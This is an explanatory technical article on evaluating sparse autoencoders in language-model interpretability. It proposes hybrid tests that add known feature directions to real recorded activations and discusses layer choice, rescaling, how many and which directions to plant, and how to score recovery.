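# Hybrid tests that plant known directions in real language-model activations

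## Sparse autoencoders and why their features are hard to check

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into simpler parts. Each part is supposed to correspond to a feature, which is a property of the text that the language model represents, such as being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its results are hard to check because nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents. A hybrid test supplies part of such a list. The experimenter adds artificial features with known directions to activity recorded from a real model, trains an SAE on the mixture, and checks whether the SAE found the added features.

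### Activations, features and superposition

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. A common place to record activations is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. (The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after L layers as a plain sum, leaving out the rescaling steps between layers:

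h = h₀ + Σₖ (aₖ + mₖ), for k from 1 to L

Here h₀ is the token's input vector, aₖ is what layer k's attention adds after drawing on other tokens, and mₖ is what the layer's feed-forward part (the MLP) adds. Because these terms are summed, a vector that an experimenter adds has the same form as a layer's contribution.

In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. The obvious approach would be to study them one at a time, but no coordinate has a special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could transform all the coordinates, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature corresponds to a fixed direction, and that an activation is roughly a weighted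 sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

h ≈ s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃ + …

where vⱼ is the direction of feature j and sⱼ is its strength on that token, zero if the feature is absent. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak one, on which only some are. The weak version has decent support: simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models appear to arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, although Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that several correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle.

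A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that language models use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with some overlap between features.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the mechanism. Their directions are 120° apart, at v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If feature 1 alone is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We can read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero. This gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The readings are wrong when more than one feature is active. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 2, the same procedure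 gives 1, 1 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If feature 2 is only half as strong as feature 1, its reading drops to zero. If all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), which no method can distinguish from that of a token with no active features.

The scheme works as long as features rarely coincide. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens are both active on one token in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, but when they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. According to Barez and colleagues, it is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same.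 The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but neurons can do that for other reasons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, then it should be possible to work backwards from many activations to the set. An SAE attempts this with two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

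f = σ(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices, b and e are vectors of constants, and training sets all four. The function σ removes small or negative values; the basic choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE. Row j of E determines when latent j fires, and column j of D, written wⱼ, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns together form the dictionary, and they are the SAE's estimate of the model's feature directions. Training minimises a loss averaged over many tokens:

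loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Designers usually fix the length of each wⱼ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every fⱼ and lengthening every wⱼ to match. The L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.

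These dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAEs' training data contained no images. The number of latents is not a count of features, because about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

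Later designs mostly change how the SAE limits its activity. The L1 penalty described above also weakens latents that should be active. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs on each token, setting the others to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes on only values above it. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation from a small group of latents alone, then from successively larger groups that each contain the last, up to the full dictionary. This encourages the small group to learn general features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the matching-pursuit SAE, which replaces the encoder with a loop that picks the dictionary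 direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder.

### Why a good reconstruction can have the wrong directions

The loss cannot compare wⱼ with vⱼ, because the vⱼ are unknown. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovery of the underlying structure is a separate endpoint. The usual working assumption is that a dictionary that does well on the objective also recovers the structure, because wrong directions should reconstruct badly when so few latents are allowed per token.

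The assumption can fail with just two features. Suppose a model has a feature for dogs, with direction (1, 0), and a feature for poodles, with direction (0, 1). Since poodles are dogs, the poodle feature is active only when the dog feature is. If each active feature has strength 1, the data contain three distinct activations, and two different dictionaries rebuild all of them without error.

| Token | Activation | Dictionary A: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Dictionary B: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
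|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | (0, 0) | no latent active | no latent active |
| Dog of another breed | (1, 0) | one latent, strength 1 | one latent, strength 1 |
| Poodle | (1, 1) | two latents, strength 1 each | one latent, strength 1.41 |

Dictionary A holds the true features, "dog" and "poodle". Dictionary B has one right direction and one that lies halfway between the two features, and its dog latent stays silent on poodles. An ordinary encoder can produce either pattern. The dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but B is sparser. On a poodle, B uses one latent and incurs an L1 penalty of 1.41λ, while A uses two and incurs 2λ. Training therefore favours B, even though its features are wrong. Researchers have found this in SAEs trained on language models and call it absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. Inspecting B's latents would not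 reveal the error, because they respond cleanly to "dogs other than poodles" and to "poodles".

A token on which only the poodle feature is active would favor A over B. Its activation would be (0, 1), which B could reach only by giving its dog latent a negative strength, and the encoder does not allow that. Whether the true directions can be found therefore depends on which combinations of features occur in the data. Theoretical work on dictionary learning reaches a similar conclusion in general form. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable if few are active at once, they seldom occur together, and their directions are well separated. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where hardly any token has more than one active feature. But these are conditions on the features themselves, so nobody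 can confirm that a language model meets them without already knowing its features.

The latents' activity can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is not. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries there is always a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. In practice, SAEs trained twice on the same data also often disagree. Nelson and colleagues use agreement between runs as their standard because, unlike recovery of the true concepts, it can be measured without access to those concepts. Agreement is only a minimum requirement, though, because every run could settle on dictionary B.

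A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in its data while missing most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four SAE designs recovered 7–9% of the true features in artificial data while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Real data, generated data and the hybrid test

On real activations, researchers have to rely on indirect signs of quality. They check whether a written description of a latent predicts when it fires, whether a latent can stand in for a classifier of some named property, or whether editing it changes the model's output as expected. Templeton and colleagues said they had no gold-standard way to judge a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a proxy. These indirect signs can mislead. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while holding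 the encoder or the decoder at, or close to, its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for SAEs trained normally. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions. The comparison does not prove that training the directions achieves nothing, since the rest of each SAE could still learn, and Shi and colleagues cite a test of causal control on which a frozen decoder did clearly worse.

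Generated activations remove this problem. The experimenter invents a set of directions, then makes each sample by randomly choosing which directions are active and how strongly, and adding them up. After training, the experimenter compares the SAE's learned dictionary with the original directions. In December 2022, researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, did this with twice as many features as dimensions. They were slightly surprised to find that a plain L1 SAE recovered the true directions almost completely over a fairly broad range of penalties. When the penalty was too small, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the directions poorly. Their results on activations from a small language model were so different that they called for further experiments to explain why.

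Success on generated data may be little evidence that an SAE will work on a real model. More elaborate generators narrow this gap but don't close it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, include features that occur together and features that depend on others, as "poodle" depends on "dog", and they present their benchmark as a lower bound. An SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, had already described the lack of ground-truth features as forcing a trade-off on anyone who evaluates SAEs, and researchers still work around it by testing on both real activations and synthetic data. *SharedSAE* (2026), which proposes one dictionary for several language models, reports its main comparison on real activations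 and then repeats it on synthetic data with 512 planted concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic models to check the indirect measures themselves, on the grounds that the true quality of an SAE can be computed only there.

A hybrid test is a compromise between the two. It keeps the real activations and adds a small number of invented features to them:

x = h + Σᵢ zᵢcᵢdᵢ

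Here h is the background activation, recorded from a real model on a real token, and i indexes the planted features. The experimenter chooses a direction dᵢ of length 1 for each feature; zᵢ is 1 on tokens where the feature fires and 0 elsewhere, and cᵢ is its firing strength. The SAE receives only the sum x, while the experimenter keeps a record of every zᵢ, cᵢ and dᵢ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build their synthetic activations from the same summed terms, but here real activity, with all its unknown structure, replaces an invented background. No established benchmark of exactly this design appears to exist as of December 2026, and much of the relevant evidence comes from closely related designs. The design provides an answer key for the planted features but not for the unknown features inside h.

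## How a hybrid test is built, step by step

Researchers already record activations, generate artificial features and train SAEs. A hybrid test combines all three in one procedure. The steps below are a proposed design, and the worked examples are calculations.

1. **Record activations.** Run a language model on ordinary text and store the activation h of every token at one site, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Set some documents aside for scoring.
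2. **Fix the directions.** Choose K vectors d₁ to d_K, each of length 1. Random vectors are the simplest choice.
3. **Draw firings and strengths.** For each token and each planted feature, decide at random whether the feature fires (zᵢ = 1, with probability pᵢ) and how strongly (cᵢ).
4. **Add the features.** Compute x = h + Σᵢ zᵢcᵢdᵢ for every token.
5. **Keep the records.** Save the directions, the labels (every zᵢ and cᵢ) and the clean copy, which is h without the planted features.
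6. **Train the SAE.** Use only x from the training documents.
7. **Score it.** On the held-out documents, compare the SAE's latents with the planted features in direction and in firing pattern. Repeat the comparison for an SAE trained on the clean copy.

Software exists for steps 2 to 4. For their fully synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a number from a normal distribution for each feature in every sample. The feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which they set so that it fires with probability p. Features with correlated numbers tend to fire together. A second normal draw gives the feature's strength, with negative values set to zero. A feature with zero strength would be labelled as firing but absent from the data, so a hybrid test should count only positive strengths as firings. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the SAELens software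 library, describes a generator that makes such draws, multiplies the strengths by a matrix of directions and adds a constant vector. To produce hybrid data, the experimenter would replace the constant vector with a recorded activation.

Most of the examples below plant 100 features in activations that have 768 coordinates and an average length of 28. Each feature fires on 1% of tokens with strength 7. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that average length, with a standard deviation of 5, for layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open model.

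### Choosing the layer and site

At many sites, real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the variance in the residual stream halfway through ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens.

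Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction, is almost useless for a hybrid test at a site where one direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An SAE could miss every planted feature at such a site and still get an excellent score.

Massive activations also distort firing strengths set relative to the average activation length, so the median length is a safer reference. Suppose one token in 128 has an activation 100 times as long as the others. The mean length is then 1.8 times the typical length, and the root mean square is 8.9 times the typical length. A feature planted at a quarter of the root mean square would be more than twice as long as a typical token's whole activation.

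The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of each text, where many of the massive activations occur. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing so cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan instead remove each activation's component along the dominant direction before training, and add it back to the SAE's output afterwards. Using a different layer may also help, since in Pythia-1.4B the dominant direction accounted for much less of the variance at the final layer.

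A large average activation causes a different problem. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that it can leave latents dead, meaning that they never fire, before training has begun. A latent whose encoder weights point away from the average gets a negative input on every token, so it receives no training signal. If γ is the length of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it, the share of latents that die this way is about

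Φ(−4.26 / γ)

for a sample of 100,000 activations, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is practically zero at γ = 1 and about a third at γ = 10. In a hybrid test, an SAE with many dead latents might miss planted features merely because it has too few working latents. Subtracting the average activation from the data first removes this cause of death. The problem is worst in models of proteins and images, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

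### Adding before or after rescaling

Training code usually transforms the activations before they reach the encoder, and the experimenter can plant features before or after that step. Some pipelines divide the whole dataset by a single number. *Priors in Time* (2025), for instance, scales activations so that their expected length is 1. This leaves all directions unchanged, so the main risk is mixing up units. A strength of 7 is a quarter of the average activation length in the example before scaling, but seven times the average length if the experimenter adds it afterward.

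Other pipelines rescale every activation separately. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains SAEs on models that control robots, subtracts a learned constant vector from each activation, then subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by its length. A feature planted before this step with a fixed strength reaches the SAE with a varying one. If the planted direction is at right angles to a background of length R, the strength after division is

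c / √(R² + c²)

With c = 7, this gives 0.29 on a token with R = 23 (one standard deviation below average) and 0.21 on a token with R = 33 (one standard deviation above). The background also shrinks whenever the feature fires, by about 3% on an average token. The model's own features go through the same distortion, so planting before rescaling is more realistic. The labels should then record the rescaled strengths that the SAE receives.

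Whitening rescales the data so that its variance is equal in all directions, which also changes the planted directions. For example, if two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, whitening divides the first by 10. A feature planted along (0.71, 0.71) then lies along (0.10, 0.99) in the SAE's training data. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, and equals 1 when they are identical. Even if the SAE learned the new direction perfectly, that direction's cosine similarity with the original would be only 0.77. The scoring code must therefore apply the same transformation to every dᵢ.

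### How many features to plant

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and planted features compete for them with the model's own features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats training as an allocation problem, in which the SAE divides its latents among features to minimise the total expected loss. On this account, a feature gets a latent only if that reduces the loss more than using the latent elsewhere would, which depends partly on how often the feature fires. The paper assumes that each latent serves a single feature and that features do not overlap, which it acknowledges is not true in practice.

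With Delisle and Tan's training settings, the SAE in the example would have 3,072 latents, of which 64 are active on each token. The table compares planting 100 features with planting 2,000, and assumes that each planted feature the SAE finds takes up one latent.

| | 100 planted features | 2,000 planted features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dictionary if all are found | 3% | 65% |
| Planted features active per token | 1 | 20 |
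| Average squared length added, relative to the background | 6% | 121% |

With 2,000 features, the planted part outweighs the real activations, and the test has lost most of its reason for using them.

Planting very few features gives an imprecise result. If an SAE finds half of 20 features, the standard error of its recovery rate is about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 features. Several runs, each with a fresh set of 100 directions, would improve precision without planting too many directions in the activations at once.

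The experimenter should choose an SAE width that people would use on the real model, whatever the value of K. SAEs for language models presumably have fewer latents than there are features to find, which tends to make them mix several features into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 synthetic features to reproduce this shortage. A hybrid test already has this shortage because of the unknown features in the background.

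### The labels and the clean copy

The labels take up little space. In the example, five million tokens, the amount of text Delisle and Tan used, would contain about five million planted firings. The labels would fill 60 megabytes, at 12 bytes per firing, while the activations would fill 15 gigabytes.

An SAE trained on the clean copy is never exposed to the planted features, so any match between its latents and the planted directions is false. The number of these matches shows how many to expect by chance. The clean copy also lets the experimenter give the SAE trained on planted data the same held-out token with and without a planted feature. A latent that has learned the feature should fire only when the feature is present.

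The third check is whether planting has changed what the SAE learns about the background. Comparing one SAE trained on the planted data with one trained on the clean copy would be misleading, because even SAEs trained on identical data often learn different features. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that about 70% of features differ between SAEs that start from different random weights. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, between 44% and 68% of features had a counterpart in another run, meaning a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The experimenter therefore needs at least two SAEs trained on the clean copy. Planting has disturbed the background only if the SAE trained on the planted data differs from the clean ones by more than the clean ones differ from each other.

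### Stored activations or a running model

An experimenter can plant a direction in a file of stored activations or inside the model while it processes text. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes the second method, under its usual name of steering, as adding a direction to the activation at a chosen layer, so that the later layers compute with the result. The two methods give identical data if the experimenter records the activation at the same place, immediately after the addition.

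They differ if the recording comes from a later layer. Suppose that the experimenter adds cd before a layer whose attention and MLP would normally contribute a + m to the residual stream. The result is

h + cd + a′ + m′

If the direction is added while the model is running, it remains in the activations, but the model's own contributions to them change in response. Through attention, it can also change activations at later tokens that are labeled as having no planted feature, which makes the labels incomplete. Such a test measures how an SAE performs on the feature combined with the changes it causes in the model. Adding the direction to stored activations instead leaves the background unchanged.

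Some injection methods directly alter the background activation. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which has a model describe SAE features in words, compares two injection methods. Its default adds a vector scaled to match the size of the activations. The alternative replaces a share α of the activation, between 10% and 30%, with the injected vector, which weakens everything else by the same share. The choice made only a modest difference to the accuracy of the descriptions, but a hybrid test should use plain addition so that real features don't weaken whenever a planted one fires.

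The main drawback of working from a file is the storage it needs. *Priors in Time* used a billion stored activations per SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates at two bytes each, that many would take up 4.6 terabytes. It therefore makes sense to keep one clean file and add planted features as each batch loads, using a saved random seed to reproduce the labels. If the file is compressed, adding the planted features after loading gives them a slight advantage, because compression has degraded only the real ones.

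### Training and scoring

If training stops too early, a feature that the network could learn can look unlearnable. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a small network with as many dimensions as features, so each feature could have its own. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, 82% of them still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. The network learned rare features more slowly because each batch contained few examples of them. An experimenter should track recovery during training and stop training only once recovery has levelled off.

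If training passes over the data more than once, the experimenter must choose whether to draw new firings for the planted features on each pass or keep the labels fixed. Delisle and Tan's settings, 20,000 steps with 4,096 activations each, amount to about 16 passes over five million tokens. Drawing new firings on each of those passes adds each planted feature to about 16 times as many different activations as fixed labels would, while the real features appear in the same activations every time. Fixed labels remove this difference by making the planted features repeat in the same way.

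The held-out set used for scoring should consist of whole documents, because neighbouring tokens in one document can have similar activations. It must also be large enough for the rarest planted feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 500,000 samples in their evaluations. In a set of that size, a feature that fires on 1% of samples would fire about 5,000 times, but one that fires on 0.001% would fire only about five times.

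The scoring code is worth testing before anything is trained. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) builds a dictionary by hand from a list of 384 known features. The dictionary contains noisy copies of 346 of them, 20 directions halfway between two features, and 658 random directions, all in shuffled order. The noise varies, so the cosine similarity between a copy and its original ranges from roughly 0.74 to nearly 1. Good scoring code should find the close copies and report no match for the 38 missing features.

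### Training a new SAE or testing a released one

Steps 6 and 7 describe an SAE trained on the planted data. Its score indicates whether this method, with these settings, would discover such a feature in activations like these. A tester can also skip the training and feed planted data to an SAE that someone else has released, but this only shows how existing latents respond.

The response is easy to calculate. If Eⱼ is the row of encoder weights for latent j, adding cd to the activation changes that latent's input by

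c (Eⱼ · d)

The latent fires if the change raises its input above the threshold. In a TopK SAE, that input must also be among the k largest.

A test with a random direction doesn't measure the quality of the SAE, because nothing in the SAE's training data pointed that way and would have led it to learn a matching latent. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 decoder directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with a random vector. Testing a released SAE this way makes sense only for directions it could have learned, such as the direction a linear classifier uses to detect a concept in ordinary text.

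Even then, a latent with the right direction may not respond. Bal searched a released SAE for GPT-2 small for 83 hand-chosen concepts and found matching latents for seven, one of which never fired when its concept was present. In a small artificial model, where the true features were known, the matching latent never fired for 2 of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one. One cause is that two features can point in exactly opposite directions. A score that ignores the sign will match a single latent to both, but the encoder can activate that latent for only one.

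A released SAE also works only with activations from the model it was trained on. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied an SAE trained on one small transformer to others that differed only in their training seed. Inside the network, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. A single rotation of the activations restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the other models had much the same structure along different directions. For a hybrid test, the model version, layer and rescaling must match those used to train the SAE.

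*How Small Can We Go?* (2026), a study of compressed activation files, also separates the two questions, measuring how compression errors affect an existing SAE and which features a retrained SAE recovers. For the existing SAE, the best predictor was how narrowly a latent makes it into the top k, which did better than firing rate or average strength in all 11 cases. For retraining, geometric measures of this kind did no better than simple activity statistics. A feature's effect on an existing SAE is therefore a poor guide to whether a new one would learn it.

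### The closest published tests

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no published test of exactly this design. The search terms were "semi-synthetic", "spike-in", "injected", "implanted", "planted" and "canary" features, combined with SAEs and crosscoders (dictionaries trained jointly on activations from several layers or models). Several of these terms refer to other methods. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), the semi-synthetic data are pairs of texts that differ in known concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) injects words into text to test whether supposed reasoning latents respond to the words alone. The canaries in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) are images with a tiny letter A in one corner.

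The two most closely related papers each use part of the design. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) takes its true directions from an SAE trained on Gemma-3-270M, keeping only those with pairwise cosine similarity below 0.2. Its activations are simulated sums of these directions, with each feature firing on 20% of samples, so the geometry is partly real but the activations contain no real background. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) uses a real model, but it measures how sensitive GPT-2 is to the artificial activations, not whether an SAE can recover their parts.

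Like *SharedSAE*, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses fully synthetic data so that the features are known, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 generated directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) comes closest to the question behind a hybrid test, because it tests whether a crosscoder can find a small number of unusual features among many ordinary ones. Its generator produced 800 million pairs of activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were present in only one of the two simulated models. All three crosscoder designs learned these exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. The paper's new design found more exclusive concepts than the other two, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive.

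## Choosing which directions to plant

The examples so far planted random directions, but experimenters can choose others, and the choice can determine the result before training starts. They can draw directions uniformly at random, draw them to match how the background varies, or confine them to a part of the space where the background varies a lot or hardly at all. They can also take directions from the model, using either concept vectors computed from labelled text or the decoder directions of an existing SAE.

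### Why the background's variance matters

For a latent of an ordinary SAE to detect a planted feature, the feature's effect on the latent's input has to stand out from the fluctuations that the background causes. Let S be the covariance matrix of the background activations, so that d′Sd is the background's variance along the direction d (d′ is d written as a row). If the encoder reads along d itself, each firing adds c to the reading, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

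c / √(d′Sd)

The encoder can do better than this, because its weights need not equal the decoder direction. With weights w, a firing adds c(w′d) and the noise is √(w′Sw). The ratio is largest when w is proportional to S⁻¹d, which emphasises the parts of d where the background is quiet. It then equals

c √(d′S⁻¹d)

For example, suppose the background has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the planted feature has strength 5 and lies at 45° to both, so that d = (0.71, 0.71). The background variance along d is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, so reading along d gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5/√50.5, or about 0.70. For the best linear reader, d′S⁻¹d is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505, and the ratio is 5√0.505, or about 3.55. This reader gives the lower-variance coordinate 100 times as much weight as the higher-variance one. If the background is normally distributed and the threshold is halfway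 between the average readings with and without the feature, reading along d misclassifies 36% of tokens, while the best reader misclassifies 4%.

The same background gives very different results for other directions of the same strength:

| Planted direction | Reading along d | Best linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), high variance only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.995, 0.100), typical draw matched to the covariance | 0.50 | 0.70 |
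| (0.71, 0.71), typical uniform draw | 0.70 | 3.55 |
| (0, 1), low variance only | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A uniform random plant can therefore be unrealistically easy to find, because part of it lies where real activations barely vary. Adding dimensions does not remove the problem. The running example has 768 coordinates, an average activation length of 28 and a strength of 7. Principal directions are at right angles to each other and ranked by variance. Suppose that the activations average to zero and that their variance along the i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i. A typical uniform plant then has a ratio of 6.8 along its own direction and 13 for the best reader, compared with roughly 1.5 and 7 for a plant matched to the covariance.

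Real activations can be far more uneven than that. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied how Llama-2-7B represents people's birth years. At the layer they used, the variance was 25,570 along the top principal direction and about 0.02 along the direction fitted by ordinary least-squares regression to predict the year. A feature planted with strength 1 would shift an activation by about 7 standard deviations along the regression direction and about 0.006 along the top principal direction.

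Emneby and colleagues also found that replacing one person's value along the least-squares direction with another's hardly changed the model's prediction of the birth decade. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, predicted the year less accurately on the data used for fitting, but swapping values along its direction, where the variance was 3.8, roughly halved the error in the predicted decade. Least squares fails here because it divides by the variance, which gives large weights to small chance correlations in low-variance directions. Dividing by the variance is also why it reads random plants so well.

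This evidence comes from one property in one language model, and Emneby and colleagues don't claim that models always store features in high-variance directions. It does show that a direction can be easy to read even if the model doesn't use it. So perhaps no natural feature has the high ratio that a uniform plant gets from low-variance directions.

### Random directions

Uniformly random directions are a natural choice in fully synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues drew their 3,200 true features uniformly from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. With so many features and no other background, the variance is about equal in every direction, and no feature gains an advantage from its direction. When features drawn this way are added to real activations, the test measures whether training can discover an unfamiliar direction, under conditions that are probably too favourable.

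How favourable uniform plants are depends on the recording site. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank, a soft count of the dimensions in use, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. It was around 90% of the available dimensions for residual streams and MLP outputs, but only about 60% for attention outputs. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the attention output's principal directions had less than 1% of the top direction's standard deviation. A uniform plant has on average a quarter of its squared length in those directions. Even if its strength were a tenth of the top direction's standard deviation, the best linear reader would reach a ratio of at least 5.

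Uniform plants can also bias a comparison between training methods. Whitening turns the planted vector in the two-coordinate example into one of length 3.55 against a background with a standard deviation of 1, and reading along the new direction is as good as the best linear reader. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, report that whitening real activations raised the accuracy of single latents as classifiers from 0.757 to 0.812 with ReLU SAEs, but lowered explained variance from 0.813 to 0.772. They suggest that reconstruction may suffer because whitening gives noisy directions the same importance as all the others. A hybrid test with uniform plants would miss this drawback and favor whitening for the extra weight it gives low-variance directions.

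By contrast, the test could penalise a method from Wang and colleagues, which starts an SAE's weights inside the subspace where the activations vary most. The latents then start with no component in the quiet directions, where uniform plants are easiest to read. Yet this starting point is useful: together with a different optimiser, it cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

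Matching the covariance removes most of this distortion. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, give a recipe: generate two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations, and take the difference between them. The mean cancels out. Scaled to length 1, the result has the same distribution as

d = S^(1/2)g / ‖S^(1/2)g‖

where g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

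Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along various directions and measured how much its predictions changed. Random directions matched to the activations' covariance had more effect than uniform ones, and about as much as differences between two real activations. This suggests that matched directions are closer to those the model uses. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found a clearer gap between real and random directions when they measured GPT-2's loss. From layer 3 onward, the loss was more sensitive to very small changes along real differences than along either kind of random direction. The covariance therefore captures some of what distinguishes real directions, but perhaps not all of it.

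One weakness of matched plants is that they resemble each other. Two uniform directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.04, compared with about 0.18 for matched directions in the 1/i example. At a site where massive activations put nearly all the variance in one direction, almost every matched plant would point along that direction or against it, so the experimenter should remove that direction before computing S.

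Confining the plants to a subspace lets the experimenter test the effect of variance separately. The experimenter computes the principal directions of the clean copy, then draws some plants from the span of the top 100, for example, and others from the span of the bottom 100, with equal firing rates and strengths. Any difference in recovery then has to come from where the features lie. Neither group is a fair sample of natural features. Any linear encoder may be unable to detect plants in the noisiest directions, so missing them would not show that training failed. Plants in the quietest directions may be recovered only because little else is active there. Reporting recovery against c√(d′S⁻¹d) for every plant would separate features that no linear encoder could read from those that the SAE could have read but missed.

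### Concept vectors from labelled text

Researchers get a concept vector by averaging a model's activations over texts that express a concept and subtracting the average over texts that express its opposite. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, using 1,000 stories written by a language model for each concept in a pair. They showed that the vectors pick out the concepts in real web text and conversations, and that adding the vectors to the activations steers the model's answers accordingly. Planting these vectors tests whether an SAE can find the kind of directions a model uses for recognisable concepts.

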